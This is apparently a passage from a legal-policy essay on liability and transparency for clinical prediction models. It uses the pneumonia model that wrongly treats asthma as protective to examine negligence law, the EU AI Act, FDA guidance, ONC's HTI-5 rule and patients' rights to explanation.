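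In negligence law, an injured patient generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused her injury. What the defendant could have foreseen depends on what people knew at the time. In the English case of *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which was thought to have seeped in through invisible cracks. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody knew of this danger in 1947. Lord Denning added that a hospital that made the same mistake in 1954 would be negligent.

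By the same reasoning, researchers in the 1990s might have had an excuse for missing the asthma pattern. A company that builds a pneumonia model today has much less excuse, because the example is famous. Once someone has published a hidden risk, competent developers should be able to name it in advance, even if they could previously have recognised it only when shown.

American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In the formula of the judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if he omits a precaution for which

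$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. In the invented hospital, the faulty model causes 190 extra deaths per 1,000 asthmatics. Even if a developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the model has such a fault, the expected loss is 0.01 × 190, or 1.9 deaths per 1,000 asthmatics. Running past records with and without asthma takes an afternoon, so the developer should do it. A clinician would have to make her own check for every patient, with less information and less time.

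The clinician can still be liable, and a court will compare their conduct with that of a reasonably competent colleague. A hospital can be liable for its staff's mistakes and sometimes for its own, such as using a model for a purpose it hasn't been tested for.

Makers can also be liable without negligence under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That defence looks weak if a standard plot of the model's curves would have exposed the fault, even if the maker never drew the plot.

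### When the explanation was on the screen

Suppose a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home because of the model's low-risk prediction, the patient dies, and, according to the hospital's log, the screen listed asthma as a reason for the prediction. The family's lawyer will say that the doctor had the warning in front of her, and the model's maker may say the same. In many US states, a maker who adequately warns the doctor about a product has no separate duty to warn the patient.

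In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst argues that AI strains negligence law partly because its users can't predict its errors. If so, a doctor whose tool came with an explanation that made an error predictable could not use that defense. Amann and colleagues cite Hacker and colleagues, who expect that contract and tort law will probably require explainability, because doctors may have to use certain tools to avoid malpractice claims.

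But Selbst also points out that people working with such systems have a limited capacity to catch errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A doctor could cite the Michigan trial in her defence, since clinicians there did badly even with heatmaps that the researchers thought were obvious. If most competent doctors would have missed the warning, it is hard to call her careless for missing it. The defence could still fail, because courts can find a whole profession's habits unreasonable.

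Whether an explanation counts as notice of a risk should depend heavily on its form. A doctor could fairly be expected to question a sentence such as "this patient's asthma lowered her predicted risk." An attribution of −0.20, listed sixth, is a poor warning, and a heatmap that also raises false alarms on sound models is hardly better. A court that treated all three as notice would penalize doctors for explanations that failed to warn them.

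We have little evidence about how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar benefit. The stories did not vary whether the doctor saw an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether explanations affect blame.

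### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies most models that guide diagnosis or treatment as high-risk, because they are medical devices that an outside body must assess. Four of its articles are relevant to hidden risks.

| Article | Duty | What it concerns | Chance of exposing the asthma pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The maker looks for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, tests the system and reduces the risks | Limits, including ones nobody has found yet | Good, if the maker asks how asthmatics are treated |
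| 13, information for users | The maker tells the hospital about the intended purpose, accuracy and circumstances that may create risks | Mostly known limits, with help in interpreting the output | Poor, unless the maker has already found it |
| 14, human oversight | The maker designs the system so that staff can understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it | Limits and individual outputs | Uncertain |
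| 86, right to an explanation | The hospital explains the model's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | Reasons for one decision | Poor |

None of these articles requires a maker to use an interpretable model or a particular explanation method. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a model be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but it works only if awareness helps them resist the bias. Article 9 is the most useful of the four because it requires the maker to look for risks. But a maker who looked only by measuring accuracy on held-out patients would still find nothing wrong with the pneumonia model.

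Article 86 applies only to uses on a separate list in the Act, which includes triage of emergency patients and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not most diagnostic software. It might therefore give patients a right to an explanation if they were sent home because of an emergency triage model's output, but it would not if a model misclassified their X-ray.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

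Makers already have duties under older medical device law. Petersen and colleagues concluded in 2022 that existing rules required safety, robustness and transparency, though often "to an uncertain degree", and that the method and rigour of assessments varied depending on which body carried them out. They also noted that a model can be approved without being as safe as it could be.

### The American condition of independent review

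US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. A model that analyses X-rays, skin photographs or heart traces fails another of the conditions, so it remains a device however well its recommendations are explained.

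For other software, FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, inputs, general method, training data and validation results. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The agency adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps clinicians. The recommendations therefore cover how the model works, its known limits and the reasons for a particular decision.

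For the pneumonia model, a description of the data could reveal more than an explanation of the logic. A doctor who reads that every patient in the training data was in hospital may realise that the model can't predict who would survive at home. A warning about unexpected data could reveal the gap in the recorded heart rates. The agency also expects the inputs to include all material information. A strict reader could argue that the pneumonia model fails this test because its inputs don't show who received intensive care.

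If a maker meets the condition and the other three, it can sell the model without the FDA's oversight. Otherwise, it can still sell the model, but as a device that the FDA oversees. The exemption thus replaces a regulator's check with a clinician's, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that clinicians will catch a hidden risk.

The agency limits this danger by excluding urgent decisions, for which it thinks clinicians have too little time to review anything. That would probably keep a pneumonia triage model for emergency departments under its oversight. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. One of the agency's examples suggests the approximate cutoff. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against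 certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events from ordinary patient data, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

### A federal label and its removal

From January 2025, another US rule required certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its validation and performance, and its known risks and limits. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses among them. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

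The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which had made this rule, has now withdrawn these requirements through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 that it published on 28 October. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 28 December 2026 and also ends developers' duty under the certification programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Duties under contracts, discrimination law and, where it applies, FDA regulation continue.

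ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. This argument is fair for doctors at the bedside, who seldom have time to read about training data, but weaker for the people who choose a hospital's software. One informatics team that reads the description properly could protect thousands of patients, even if no doctor opens it.

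The label would have listed the asthma pattern as a known risk only if the developer had found it. But a statement that the model was built for forecasting, not for deciding which patients to send home, could have prevented the same deaths. Losing the duty to manage risks may be the greater loss, because that duty gave developers a reason to look for unknown faults.

Hospitals can still ask for all of this. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their contracts, because many capabilities that certification used to guarantee will now depend on what buyers negotiate. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians had objected that trimming the requirements leaves them to vet AI themselves.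 ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Meanwhile, a court might still expect a small hospital to have asked, even though a hospital with no data scientists may not know what to ask for.

### The UK regulator's experts

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software designed for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring as a medical device. In 2024 it issued voluntary principles on transparency with the FDA and Health Canada. They encourage makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limits, and its logic "when available". They give more weight to what a user needs to know than to a complete account of the calculation.

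The MHRA's expert group also held four workshops on a model of heart attack risk. Alattal and colleagues report that its members compared three models fitted to 10,000 synthetic patient records with 22 variables. Logistic regression, the easiest to interpret, had an AUC of 0.90. The random forest, which the group ranked as more complex, had an AUC of 0.96, and the neural network, which it ranked as the most complex, had an AUC of 0.80.

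The paper favours an interpretable model wherever it performs as well as a black box. That would rule out the neural network here but would not settle the choice between the other two models. The paper also suggests turning part of a device's safety requirements into requirements for explanations. For the pneumonia model, a regulator could ask the maker to show how each diagnosis changes the predicted risk and to justify every case where a diagnosis lowers it. The maker could much more easily satisfy a general instruction to be transparent without finding any problems.

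### What patients learn now

Patients often learn nothing about a model's role in their care, and disclosure rules vary by location. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, with an exception for emergencies. Patients who receive this notice still do not learn what could go wrong with the model.

Consent law requires doctors to disclose the risks of treatment. In the UK, since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the test has been whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would think a risk significant. Amann and colleagues argue that doctors should at least be able to explain what a model takes as input, what it produces and how it learned from examples. They compare this with an MRI scan, where patients need to know the core principles and especially the risks, but not every detail. They say doctors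 can't give this information about an opaque system.

The MRI comparison may support the opposite conclusion. A patient doesn't need to understand the physics of MRI to decide about a scan, but she does need to know that the magnet can be dangerous if she has certain implants. Likewise, an asthmatic with pneumonia would gain little from a description of how the model learns, but she would want to know that nobody had tested it on asthmatics who went home. Her doctor can tell her this even if the model is a complete black box, but only if the maker or the hospital has found it out.

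European data protection law gives some people a right to the reasons for an individual decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could say how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would be useful in medicine, because a patient might learn that her predicted risk would have been higher without asthma. However, the right concerns automated decisions, so it probably doesn't cover a decision that a doctor makes herself after seeing a prediction.

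### What patients understand and notice

The studies of laypeople described earlier give little reason to expect patients to judge a model's reasoning well, although a plain warning helped the students in the bowel disease experiment. The participants were not deciding about their own care, so real patients may pay closer attention.

Explanations of how to change a prediction need particular care. Alattal and colleagues suggest that they could help patients see how to alter their risk factors, but altering a factor lowers risk only if that factor causes the disease. In the kidney example, insulin did not cause the disease.

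Patients are better placed to check facts about themselves. Sigall Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed people at three US healthcare organisations who had read their doctors' notes. About one in five (4,830 of 22,889) reported a mistake, and 42% of those thought it was serious. The mistakes included wrong diagnoses, histories and medicines, all of which a prediction model might use. Some of the patients' judgements were probably wrong, but a doctor meeting a patient for the first time would have trouble spotting many of the real errors.

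Suppose the pneumonia model estimates a patient's risk at 8.9%, and the hospital sends home anyone below 10%. The patient reads the list of facts the model used and says she has never had asthma. The doctor deletes the entry, and the estimate rises to 10.9%. The hospital now admits her, and the doctor has also learned that the model treats asthma as protective, although neither of them was looking for a fault.

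The patient needed only a list of the inputs to spot the wrong entry. A display of the five largest attributions might well have left out asthma, as in the earlier example, and so hidden the error. Patients may also know things that are missing from their records, such as that they never took a listed medicine, or that the hospital sent them straight to intensive care the last time they had pneumonia. If an asthmatic patient tells a doctor about being sent straight to intensive care, the doctor learns why asthma looks safe in the records.
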